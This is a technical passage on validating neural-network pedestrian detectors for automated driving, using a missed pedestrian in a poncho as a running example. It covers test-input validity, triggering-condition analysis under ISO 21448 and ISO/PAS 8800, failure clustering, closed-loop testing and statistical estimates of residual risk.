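Fitting a car with a new camera model could make every image differ slightly from the training data without changing what the images show. If a child stood where a traffic cone usually stands, few pixels would change, but the car would have to respond very differently.

### Whether it can occur and whether a person could recognise it

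For a generated input, the team also has to ask whether the scene can occur and whether a competent human would still recognise it. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the domain, so a picture of a car is invalid for a network that classifies animals. They distinguish validity from realism, because a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

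An input can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A cartoon figure pasted into the middle of a road is easy to recognise but won't occur in real driving. A pedestrian in dense fog can occur, but may be invisible to any human driver.

A car's failure to detect a pedestrian in fog still matters even if a human driver could not see the pedestrian either. A careful driver who cannot see slows down, so the right requirement may be to slow down rather than to detect the pedestrian. Radar may also detect a pedestrian whom a human cannot see. Human recognition therefore helps to establish the correct output, but a human's failure to recognize something does not show that the scene is irrelevant.

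### Filtering by distribution and judging by eye

Test generators can produce thousands of failures, and researchers have tried to use the training distribution to identify which ones matter. *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports 451 experiment configurations on 42 networks with 1.2 million test inputs. Taking the distribution into account in testing and retraining improved results by up to 21.5% over retraining that ignored it.

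In a short follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) added an out-of-distribution (OOD) filter to existing test generators. On CIFAR-10, the filter cut the errors found with one search criterion from 24,646 to 10,983, or by 55.44%. With a finer criterion, it cut them only from 3,656 to 3,299. Berend thinks the discarded errors are probably irrelevant to the system's task.

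That is a fair assumption for CIFAR-10, where the task is to sort pictures like those in the dataset. But a pedestrian detector has to work on real roads, and such a filter could discard the poncho scene as irrelevant. Berend also found that retraining on OOD errors alone reduced accuracy by 54.62% on average, which is a good reason to check such errors before adding them to the training set. However, Berend measured accuracy on other generated errors, so the result does not show whether an OOD failure is hazardous.

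Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, went further and treated an input as valid only if it followed the training distribution. They ran three test generators on eight networks, four that read handwritten digits and four that read photographed house numbers. They checked validity with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and does this better for images like those it was trained on. By this measure, 42% of the generated tests were invalid on average, including every input from one generator.

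Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with a different generative model. For one of the digit networks, the autoencoder had classed less than 1% of the inputs from a tool called DLFuzz as invalid. The second model classed all the DLFuzz inputs for the digit networks as invalid. Whether an image counts as valid can thus depend heavily on the model used to check it.

They also found that invalid inputs can inflate neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. In one example, adding invalid inputs raised coverage from 0.692 to 0.808. A team that dismisses failures because the inputs were invalid should therefore also exclude those inputs when it calculates coverage.

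Riccio and Tonella compared automated validators with human assessors. They ran each of five test generators on up to three tasks (handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of everyday objects) and recruited 220 people to assess the images, two per image. The two automated validators accepted 84% of the images as valid and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time.

Compared with the human assessors, the validators were too strict on some house numbers and too lenient on some everyday objects. For the house numbers, one generator produced black-and-white digits instead of coloured photographs. One validator rejected all 100 of these images and the other rejected 99, but the two assessors recognised a house number in 61% of the images on which they agreed. For the everyday objects, the validators accepted every image, including some incoherent patchworks of familiar textures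 from one generator. The assessors agreed on ten of that generator's images and rejected four of them.

A generated image may be recognisable but no longer match its original label. Every digit test in the study started from a 5, and the generators counted any other answer from the network as an error. On average, humans still saw a 5 in only 38% of the valid house-number images. The network may have classified the rest correctly. Before the team investigates the poncho failure further, someone should check that the altered picture still shows a recognisable person.

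In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the network's. They gave about 2,000 participants a fifth of a second per picture to decide whether it showed a car. Each picture was altered in one of eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changed brightness. They measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1 and found the point at which human performance dropped significantly. For frost this was 0.84, so a network has to be as accurate on images frosted up to that level as on the originals.

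None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls varied widely. The common network ResNet50 lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy under added noise, while another network lost eight points when the contrast changed. The researchers did not find the failures surprising, since nobody had trained the networks on the full range of changes that humans tolerate. They still counted these results as failures, which is the right way to treat errors on out-of-distribution inputs that a person can recognize.

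Hu and colleagues' method covers changes to the whole image, such as frost, but not new content, such as a poncho. The human baseline may also be too lenient on the network, because people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, which is less time than a driver usually gets. And even if people can tolerate a change, the car may not encounter it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that heavy snow may matter less for cars in tropical regions.

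These studies are four to six years old, and their percentages describe small pictures and early tools. Generators can now render whole street scenes that look like photographs, so unrecognisable images are probably less of a problem. Wrong labels may be a bigger one, because a reviewer cannot tell from a convincing picture that the generator has turned a pedestrian into a bollard. In 2020, testers had little besides the dataset to show them which inputs mattered, but ISO/PAS 8800 now gives teams a place to define the input space separately from the dataset.

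### The argument from unrealism

A team that wants to dismiss the poncho failure may argue that the input is unrealistic, so the failure does not matter. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The input is unrealistic.
2. An unrealistic input cannot occur inside the ODD.
3. Nothing that can occur inside the ODD triggers the same weakness.
4. Therefore the failure does not matter.

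The short version leaves out the two middle steps, and these are the hardest to defend.

Even the claim that an input is unrealistic needs support, particularly if it is based on a learned score. Berend set the filter's threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data's scores, so it treats about one training image in a hundred as out of distribution. The autoencoder of Dola and colleagues rejected 2.4% of the genuine house-number photographs in the test set, or about 625 of 26,032. Such error rates are acceptable for many purposes, but this kind of filter tends to reject unusual images, and a SOTIF team is looking for unusual real scenes.

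An artificial-looking image can also show something that could really happen. In a rendered scene of someone in a poncho pushing a bin across a street in the rain, the wet asphalt may have the wrong shine and the poncho may hang too stiffly, but people do cross streets this way. The team should therefore assess the event separately from the rendering, for instance by staging the scene with a real poncho on a closed road. Some apparently impossible images also have real counterparts. A billboard or a reflection in a glass front, for example, could produce much the same camera image as a pedestrian floating three metres above the road.

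Even if the scene cannot occur, the failure may expose a weakness that real scenes trigger. If a generator erases a pedestrian's legs and the detector then misses the person, the detector probably relies on legs, which bins, low walls and long coats hide every day. The team can test this by building scenes that could occur, with the pedestrian's legs hidden.

However, not every generated failure has a real counterpart. Henriksson and colleagues point out that increasing neuron coverage with artificial samples does not necessarily reproduce the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs a network meets in reality. The team therefore has to run the test before drawing a conclusion either way.

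A team can sometimes justify dismissing a failure on the grounds that the input is unrealistic. Suppose the detector misses a person when the generator covers a tenth of the image with randomly coloured pixels. The team shows that no working camera of this type could produce the pattern. It then replaces the pixels with mud, wet leaves and glare from a low sun, and the detector finds the person each time. The team can then reasonably dismiss the failure, and an outsider can check each step. In a UL 4600 safety case, the claim that an input is unrealistic would likewise need its own evidence.

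### Reasonable foreseeability

Many disputes will concern scenes that are possible but odd. A useful test is whether the team could reasonably have foreseen them. ISO 21448 uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" for misuse, and the same idea works for inputs. Someone who knows the roads in the ODD should be able to say whether the fleet is likely to encounter a scene during its lifetime. For example, the fleet is clearly likely to encounter a person in a poncho with a bin, but a team could reasonably decide not to collect training images of a piano falling from a crane, even though that is conceivable.

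Whether a condition is foreseeable is a judgement about the world, so the evidence should come from sources such as weather records, accident reports, refuse-collection schedules and local residents. By that standard, the mid-block crossing in Tempe was foreseeable, whatever was in Uber's data. What is foreseeable also changes over time. Electric scooters were rare in most cities before 2018 and common soon afterwards, so a dataset from 2016 would have been a poor guide to what a car would meet in 2020.

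A dataset is a sample of what happens on the road. Suppose the wet road, the bin and the poncho occur together in one pedestrian encounter in 50,000, and the training set contains 50,000 pedestrians chosen at random. The chance that it contains no such case is about 37%, and higher if the recording crews didn't work in the rain. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 200 pedestrians a day would meet the combination about four times a day.

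## Tracing a failure back to its cause and forward to the vehicle

The team could estimate four encounters a day only because it already knew which conditions to count. After a failed test it usually has just an image, and nobody can look up how often that image occurs on the road. Nor can the manufacturer build a sensor to detect it or exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD). The team therefore has to trace the failure back to a condition of the scene, such as "a person on a wet road at dusk whose clothing hides their arms and legs". It then has to work out what the car does when the bounding box is missing.

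A good description lets someone who has never seen the failing image recreate the scene. "Low contrast" is too vague because it fits thousands of scenes that the detector handles well. Giving the poncho's brand and model would be too narrow because a rain cape or a blanket might cause the same failure.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Clause 13.4.2 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Safety analysis based on the results of testing", covers this work in less than a page, according to ISO's public contents list. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), by Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE, describes the same activity without citing the clause. The paper applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery.

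When testing reveals AI errors, they write, the team typically starts with a risk evaluation, which estimates how the failed test affects safety. The team then does a root-cause analysis to find the underlying problem in the safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the model. Finally, it defines measures to prevent, detect or control the root causes. This order makes sense, since finding a root cause takes a lot of work and many errors are harmless. But the team cannot estimate the risk properly until it knows which condition causes the error, so the first evaluation can only be rough, and the team will have to repeat it later.

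If the result were only a folder of failing images, it would not meet two other requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 that Hawkins summarises. The AI team has to record each known insufficiency together with the part of the input space where it occurs. It must also be able to trace every refined safety requirement to a source, which can be a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a root cause or influencing factor behind an insufficiency.

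*Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a presentation by a software vendor and a consultancy, sorts the causes of insufficiencies by the clause that deals with them. Clause 11 covers data problems, clause 10 covers model design problems, and clause 9 covers gaps in the requirements. The AI team then reports the insufficiencies and their triggering conditions to the people who specify the vehicle function under ISO 21448.

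Knowing the root cause of a failure, for example that recording crews stayed home when it rained, helps the team repair the network. The team also needs to know the triggering condition to reproduce the failure in a car and estimate how often it will happen.

### Looking for scenes that the experts cannot explain

One way to find triggering conditions is to write down what experts already believe and look for scenes that do not fit. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, did this for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Their car had four lidars on its roof and a neural network that drew boxes around surrounding vehicles. The recordings came mostly from European motorways and included reference boxes for the vehicles that were really there. The method has six steps:

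1. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this case, the weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle) and truncation (part of the vehicle is outside the field of view) affect whether the system misses a vehicle.
2. A program uses 80% of the data to fill in the probabilities. For an outcome *x* under conditions *u*, the probability is the number of objects with both *u* and *x*, divided by the number with *u*.
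3. For each object in the other 20%, the program looks up the probability of what actually happened.
4. It turns this into a p-value, which is roughly the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable.
5. It flags a scene if more than 5% of the objects in it have a p-value below 5%.
6. The experts inspect the flagged scenes and propose conditions that their diagram lacks. The program adds a proposed condition, learns the probabilities again and repeats the test. If it now flags fewer scenes, the proposal counts as valid, though the experts still decide whether to accept it.

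Suppose the system misses a fully visible vehicle without reflections only 1% of the time, and only 2% of the training objects had outcomes that unlikely. Each such miss then has a p-value of about 0.02. If a test scene contains ten vehicles and the system makes two such misses, a fifth of the scene's objects have p-values below the 5% limit, so the program flags the scene. Unexpected successes also count, such as finding a vehicle that the system would normally miss, so a flagged scene does not always contain a failure.

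On average, the program flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts looked at 62 scenes flagged for surprising results in detecting vehicles. They suggested a new condition for 33 and found no explanation for the other 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions each came up 20 times. Errors in the reference boxes came up eight times, so some apparent failures were mistakes in the labels.

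The table gives the results of the second round for the proposals that the researchers tested.

| Proposal | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban setting affects misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation has no effect on misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |
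| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29.02% | Rejected |

Adding a condition does not automatically improve the result, as the last two rows show, which makes the drop for traffic density more credible. The result for the urban setting says little, because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. (Elsewhere the paper puts the dataset at around 20,000 instances, so the two counts probably use different units.)

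The method's main weakness is that it finds associations in recorded data without changing anything to see what happens. Adee and colleagues concede that a third factor might explain the apparent effect of traffic density. Vehicle size is one possibility, since dense traffic may include more lorries. It came up as often as traffic density, but the researchers did not test it. Traffic density remains what ISO 21448 calls a potential triggering condition, because nobody has yet established that it causes the misses.

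The method also depends on labels. The program cannot test "cars loaded on a trailer", which the experts noticed in five scenes, until somebody marks every such case in the data, and the same would be true of ponchos. The experts may also fail to think of the right condition. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, distinguishes complete ignorance of this kind from ordinary chance and incomplete knowledge, and argues that it always remains possible for a vehicle in open traffic. The 29 unexplained scenes could involve any of the three.

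### Changing one parameter at a time

In simulation, unlike in recorded data, a team can change one thing in a scene and see whether the result changes. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for such an analysis of a test robot with four lidars and an emergency brake. In the nominal scenario, the robot drives at constant speed along a dry, one-way road in clear weather towards a stationary object. The researchers then add one condition at a time, so that they can tell which one caused any change.

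They trace each condition to the part of the system it affects, which can be the sensor, the software that interprets its data, the decision to brake, or the brakes. Heavy snow might shorten the lidar's range so much that the robot detects an object too late. Heavy fog might look like an object and make the robot brake for nothing. Heavy rain might leave the lidar unaffected but lengthen the stopping distance.

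The robot brakes when the object comes closer than a minimum distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)² / 2*b*

Here *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the highest acceleration during that time and *b* the braking deceleration. With the robot's values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²), the distance is about 40 metres.

The formula also gives a threshold for the effect of rain. A robot that keeps a constant speed travels about 14 of the 40 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 26. It can stop in that distance if the wet road allows a deceleration of at least 3.7 m/s². Rain therefore contributes to a collision in this scenario only if it makes the road too slippery for that deceleration. This threshold is more useful than the statement that "heavy rain is dangerous" because the team can compare it with friction measurements from real roads.

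For most conditions no formula is available, so the team has to find the threshold by running the simulation many times. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, built the procedure into commercial test software. They express each condition as limits on measurable quantities. Heavy snow, for example, means visibility of at most 500 metres, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and road friction reduced by a factor of 0.8. For heavy snow at night, the software applies the stricter of the two light limits, less than 1 lux.

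The software then varies the quantities and compares the results with the nominal run. If performance drops, the condition is no longer just "potential", and its threshold is the value at which the drop begins. Both papers describe procedures but report no measured thresholds. The road-sign example from Hawkins gives one: the network kept its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. But that setting describes how strongly a program altered the images, with haze as a substitute for fog. A vehicle-level team can't use it until someone works out the corresponding visibility in metres.

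Adding conditions one at a time to an easy scene can miss a failure that needs the poncho, the bin and the wet road together. The team should also start from the failing scene and remove one condition at a time. The detector finds the person without the poncho, without the bin or without the wet road, so the failure needs all three. Testing a scene with a dozen conditions this way takes a dozen runs.

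The quality of the results is limited by the quality of the simulator. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues say the main difficulty is realistic sensor models, because they are complex to develop and need a lot of computing power. A single change in the scene may also alter several things in the image. If the team replaces the grey poncho with a yellow coat, the outline, colour and brightness all change, and the team needs further runs to separate their effects.

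### Grouping failures by what the network used

Both of these methods need someone to suggest a condition. If the test generator has produced thousands of failures, the team may prefer to sort them into groups first, then look for what the images in each group have in common. A tool called HUDD does this for networks that process images. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced it, and *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) describes how it works.

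For each failing image, HUDD calculates a heatmap, which records how much each neuron in a layer of the network contributed to the wrong output. It then groups the heatmaps step by step, merging the most similar ones first. HUDD repeats this for every layer and keeps the groups from the layer where they are most uniform. The idea is that images with the same cause of failure should have similar heatmaps, even if they look different to a person.

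HUDD does not name the groups, so engineers look through the images in each group and decide what they share. The tool can speed this up by playing a group as an animation at 100 images a minute. In a test on a network that estimates where an eye is looking, the pupil was barely visible in two groups of images. In another group, the eye was looking straight ahead, a direction that the developers had never trained the network to recognise. The network labelled some of these images "top centre" and others "top left", although the cause was the same. It also labelled images in a different group "top centre", where the cause was different. Sorting the failures by wrong label would therefore have mixed up the causes.

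A later tool, SAFE, groups failures by comparing features of the images, so it does not need access to the inside of the network. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) applies it to a network that estimates head pose, where a hidden eye was a plausible cause of one group of failures. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) then compared 99 ways of forming the groups. With the best one, almost all the images in each group showed the same failure scenario, even when that scenario made up a small share of the failures. This matters for ponchos, which may account for a handful of failures among thousands.

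These examples are easier than street scenes because an eye or a face fills the whole image. In a street scene, many things vary at once, and two failures may have similar heatmaps because of the camera angle. The team should also compare each group of failures with similar images on which the network succeeded. If 80% of the failing images show a wet road, that isn't evidence that wet roads cause the failures if 80% of all the test images show one too.

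The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists attention and saliency maps, which include heatmaps of this kind, among the measures in an informative annex. They can support a suspicion about the cause, but the name an engineer gives to a group is still a guess. The natural next step is to test that guess by changing the input, for instance by hiding a pedestrian's legs in new scenes and changing nothing else.

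### Help from vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so it can do some of the describing and naming. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) notes that such models already group images well by what they show. The paper searches the logs of autonomous systems for recurring kinds of failure that nobody has defined beforehand. Because logs cover a stretch of time, they can reveal problems that no single image would, such as a box that keeps appearing and disappearing. A VLM could also add missing labels, for instance by marking everyone in loose rainwear, so that testers could check a condition nobody thought of when collecting the data.

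A VLM can give a plausible explanation without relying on the image. Asked why a detector missed a pedestrian at dusk, it may cite the poor light because that is what people usually write about such cases. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) proposes a test for this in VLMs that answer questions about driving scenes. The test first finds questions that the models get wrong. It then asks for a yes-or-no answer with a short explanation of the visual evidence, and repeats the question without the image, with an altered image and in different words. If the explanation stays the same without the image, the model cannot have based it on the image. A safety team can run the same test on a VLM that names groups of failures.

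*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) tests VLMs with images that differ in a single respect, such as whether an object is present, how many there are, or which way it faces. It then checks whether information about that difference reaches the model's last layer. The paper calls a failure perceptual if the information does not reach that layer, and cognitive if it does but the answer is still wrong. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the remedy is probably different, since more training on how to answer will not help if the model did not detect the object. Greater distance weakened the internal representation of even something as simple as the presence of an object.

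VLMs make the search for candidate causes faster and cheaper, but a cause proposed by a VLM needs the same intervention test as one proposed by an engineer.

### From the missing box to the moving car

Once the team knows that loose rainwear on a wet road causes the detector to miss people, it has to find out whether the car would hit them. Several other parts of the system act between the detector and the brakes. In the platform that Hawkins describes, a database of objects combines the network's output with information from other channels and tracks each object over time. The software that decides what to do can wait for more frames before it acts. These later stages can correct an error or add one. For example, the database has limited room, so it has to merge or discard some objects.

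In principle, the vehicle-level team should have worked this out beforehand and given the AI team a permissible error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes such targets exist, but argues that they do not for level 3 systems. An AI team without a target must itself trace the failure through the system.

Mickle and Nelson give an example of a target that takes the later stages into account. The probability that the network misses a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames must be below one in a million per hour of driving. Whether two misses in a row are dangerous still depends on the speed, the distance and the tracker.

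On the wet street at dusk, the detector could miss the person in fourteen frames in a row and the car would still stop in time. If the tracker reports a person only after three detections in a row, a common kind of precaution against false alarms, that margin shrinks to twelve frames. A detector that misses the person in the first twelve frames and finds them in the next three causes no collision. But if the detector finds the person only in every second frame, the tracker never gets three detections in a row and the car does not brake. In the first fifteen frames, the harmless pattern has twelve misses and the fatal one has seven, so an average score per frame would rank the fatal pattern as better.

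A radar could make the second pattern harmless too, if it detects the metal frame of the bin and the software brakes in response. But if the software uses the camera to confirm radar detections, the radar may not help at all.

### Testing in the loop

The easiest way to follow a failure forward is to feed the detector's recorded outputs into the rest of the software and check whether it commands braking. However, the recording does not change in response to the software's commands, even if the car would have slowed down or moved over and the next images would have been different. Closed-loop testing avoids this problem because the network's output moves a simulated car, and the car's new position determines the next image.

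This matters most for errors that build up. At 50 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from its lane's direction drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second, or roughly a metre in four seconds. In a test on recorded images, every frame was taken from where the human driver kept the car, so small steering errors don't accumulate. In a closed-loop test, each error moves the car a little further from the middle of the lane, and the images become less and less like the training data.

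Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared tests on fixed datasets with tests in a simulator for networks that steer a car. Many safety violations that appeared in simulation did not show up in the dataset tests, but large errors on the datasets always led to serious violations in simulation. The researchers could not identify situations in which dataset tests could replace simulation.

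The second of these findings does not apply to a pedestrian detector. The networks in the study steered the car directly, so a large error directly affected the steering. A detector's output passes through a tracker and a planner, alongside data from other sensors, and any of these may compensate for even a complete miss. The team therefore has two reasons to test in the loop. Many component failures will turn out to cause no hazard, so treating them all as urgent would waste effort. Also, some hazards arise only from the interaction of parts that each looked acceptable alone, and a team that starts from a list of component failures will never find them.

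A simulated collision doesn't prove that a real car would collide on a road. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical vehicle with a faithful digital copy of it. Some results carried over, but important differences remained. A small vehicle on a test track has simpler surroundings than a car on a street, so the differences could well be larger for a real car. A sensible approach for the poncho would be to use simulation to find the few scenes that matter most, then repeat them on a closed road with a dummy in a real poncho.

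### Components with a "QM" rating

The forward step can also end too early if the team relies on ratings from ISO 26262. These combine the severity of the possible harm, exposure (how likely the car is to be in the situation) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). Low combinations receive the rating "quality management" (QM). Abbaspour and colleagues argue that components that use AI can still need safety analysis when they have this rating, although many engineers conclude that a QM component needs none.

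In their example, the function offers hands-off driving on a road that only resembles a motorway. They rate severity as S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive), exposure as E2 (low) and controllability as C2 (normally controllable), which gives QM. They then assess the same situation under ISO 21448, which considers only severity and controllability at this stage. Both are above zero, so the team has to assess the residual risk, however rare the situation is. A cause tree, which traces the collision back to its possible causes, includes a learning problem in the perception software.

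The QM rating also depends heavily on the driver. With the same severity and exposure, a situation that is difficult to control (C3) would be rated ASIL A, the lowest of the four levels that carry safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues doubt that drivers will always know when they may let go of the wheel. A driver who trusts the car's offer is less likely to notice that the car has made it on the wrong road.

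They then derive requirements for the perception software. At least five times a second, it must calculate a confidence value for whether the car is inside the ODD. If the value falls below 0.80, the system must begin alerting the driver and slowing the car within 100 milliseconds. The team then measures the remaining risk in tests and compares it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the minimum confidence to 0.85.

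The central argument is convincing because a QM rating concerns malfunctions, and a network can put the car on the wrong road without one. But the example does not show how large the danger is, because the researchers assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion without measuring it. Their demand for a full SOTIF assessment of every AI perception component also goes further than the argument requires. A short check of whether an error could injure someone, and whether people could easily prevent it, would identify the hands-off function as needing a full assessment and let the team set aside a network that only adjusts dashboard brightness.

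## Unknown unsafe scenarios and what testing says about them

Even a full SOTIF assessment of the hands-off function would cover only scenarios that somebody had thought of or a test had revealed. On the road, the car will also meet scenarios the team never considered, and it may behave dangerously in some of them. ISO 21448 requires evidence about these too. Failed tests can show that such scenarios exist, but not how much risk they pose.

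### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the four resulting areas and the standard's aims for the two hazardous ones. The table's aims for Areas 1 and 4 follow from that summary.

| Area | Scenarios | Example | Aim |
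|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The car stops for a person in an ordinary coat on a dry afternoon | Enlarge this area and keep it safe when the design changes |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The team knows that the car does not brake for the person in the poncho | Evaluate the risk and modify the function until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The car would hit somebody in a situation that the team has not identified | Show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
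| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The car would handle an odd scene well, but nobody has tried it | No separate risk target; exploration moves these scenarios to Area 1 |

Area 3 contains the unknown unsafe scenarios, which the 2022 edition calls unknown hazardous scenarios. In the standard's diagram, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, a thousand hazardous scenarios that each occur once in a billion hours together occur once per million hours. A single scenario that occurs once in 10,000 hours is a hundred times as frequent.

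Clause 10 of the standard covers known scenarios. The team tests the sensors, planning software, actuators and integrated system, then evaluates the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, this risk is not unreasonable if the probability of the known hazardous scenarios meets the validation targets, the pass marks for the tests. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios and requires the team to demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria.

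In ISO's 2021 draft, the titles of both clauses covered only "hazardous" scenarios, but the published edition dropped that word. The broader titles fit better, because a team has to test a known scenario before it can tell whether the scenario is hazardous.

The team can estimate how often the poncho scene occurs and test how often the car fails to brake in it. It can do neither for a scenario nobody has identified, so it needs a statistical statement about all such scenarios together. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

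### Unknown to whom

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains "known" and "unknown" as the prior knowledge "one may have" about what occurs in operation. This does not specify whose knowledge counts, so "unknown" could mean unknown to the team, to the whole industry, or to everyone.

The release decision depends on what the team itself knows, because a team cannot evaluate a scenario it has not identified. But if others know about the scenario, the team can learn of it with little effort. For example, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Another company can read this and quickly test its own detector. Teams can also learn about such scenarios from accident records and shared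 scenario databases.

If a scenario is unknown to the whole industry, the team has to discover it by driving, simulation or analysis. Some scenarios are unknown because they do not exist yet, as was the case in 2016 for those involving shared electric scooters.

The scenarios the team knows about also differ from those the network has learned. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples outside the training distribution as an example of unknown unsafe inputs, and samples outside the ODD as an example of known unsafe ones, but neither classification always holds. After the failed test, the team knows about the poncho scene, but the scene is still unlike the training data. A training set of millions of images may also contain a dangerous situation that nobody on the team has looked at.

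### What one find changes

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual path of a hazard. Identifying it moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating it then moves it to Area 1. The poncho scene follows this path only if the car fails to brake. If the radar stops the car in time, the scene was in Area 4 and moves straight to Area 1.

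After finding a failure, the team knows about one more hazardous scenario, but it still does not know how many remain, because it did not know how many there were to begin with. This would be true even after five hundred finds, since the number found depends on how long and how cleverly the team searched. When a test generator stops producing new kinds of failure, the car may have few weaknesses left, or the generator may have exhausted the kinds of scenario it can produce.

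### Failures from a search and failures on the road

Most test generators search for failures by repeatedly changing a scene in whatever direction makes the network perform worse. The share of generated scenes that produce a failure therefore depends on the search as well as on the car.

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a network that detects runways. The network failed on 57.2% of the samples chosen by a guided search, but on only 0.6% of randomly drawn samples. The guided search found failures far faster, but treating 57.2% as the failure rate in operation would overestimate it almost a hundredfold.

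A failure rate on the road needs a statement of how often each situation occurs there. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) puts this into its definition:

*p* = *P*₀(*f*(*X*) ≤ *γ*)

Here *X* is a traffic situation drawn at random, *P*₀ is the distribution of situations in standard traffic, *f* measures how safely the car handles the situation, and *γ* is the threshold below which the result counts as a failure. A search samples from a different distribution. The team can sample from *P*₀ directly by driving randomly chosen routes at the times and in the weather that customers will drive in. It can then divide the number of failures by the hours driven to estimate the failure rate.

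DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that random tests can consist almost entirely of safe cases and produce too few failures to estimate a failure rate. A compromise is to oversample difficult situations, then correct for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the probability of the situation on the road divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of pedestrian encounters on the road happen on wet streets at dusk, but half of the 1,000 encounters in a simulated test do. The car fails in 50 of those 500 encounters and in one of the other 500, so the raw failure rate is 5.1%. Dividing each group's share of encounters on the road by its share in the test gives a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for each failure on a wet street at dusk and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the other failure. The weighted failures add up to 2.98 in 1,000 encounters, so the estimated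 failure rate on the road is about 0.3%.

Two thirds of that estimate comes from the single failure in ordinary conditions, so one such failure more or fewer would change it greatly. The correction also requires the team to know both probabilities, and the probability in the test can be hard to work out when a search picks each scene based on earlier failures. If a generator has no rainwear in its library, its scenes will contain no ponchos, and weighting can't correct for that.

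### Driving without a dangerous event

Suppose a team has driven *T* hours on representative roads without a dangerous event. If such events occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). At a rate of 3/*T*, this is *e*^(−3), or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*, because at any higher rate an event-free run this long would be less than 5% likely.

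An annex to ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning to derive the amount of test driving. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the formula as

*τ* = −ln(*α*)/*A*

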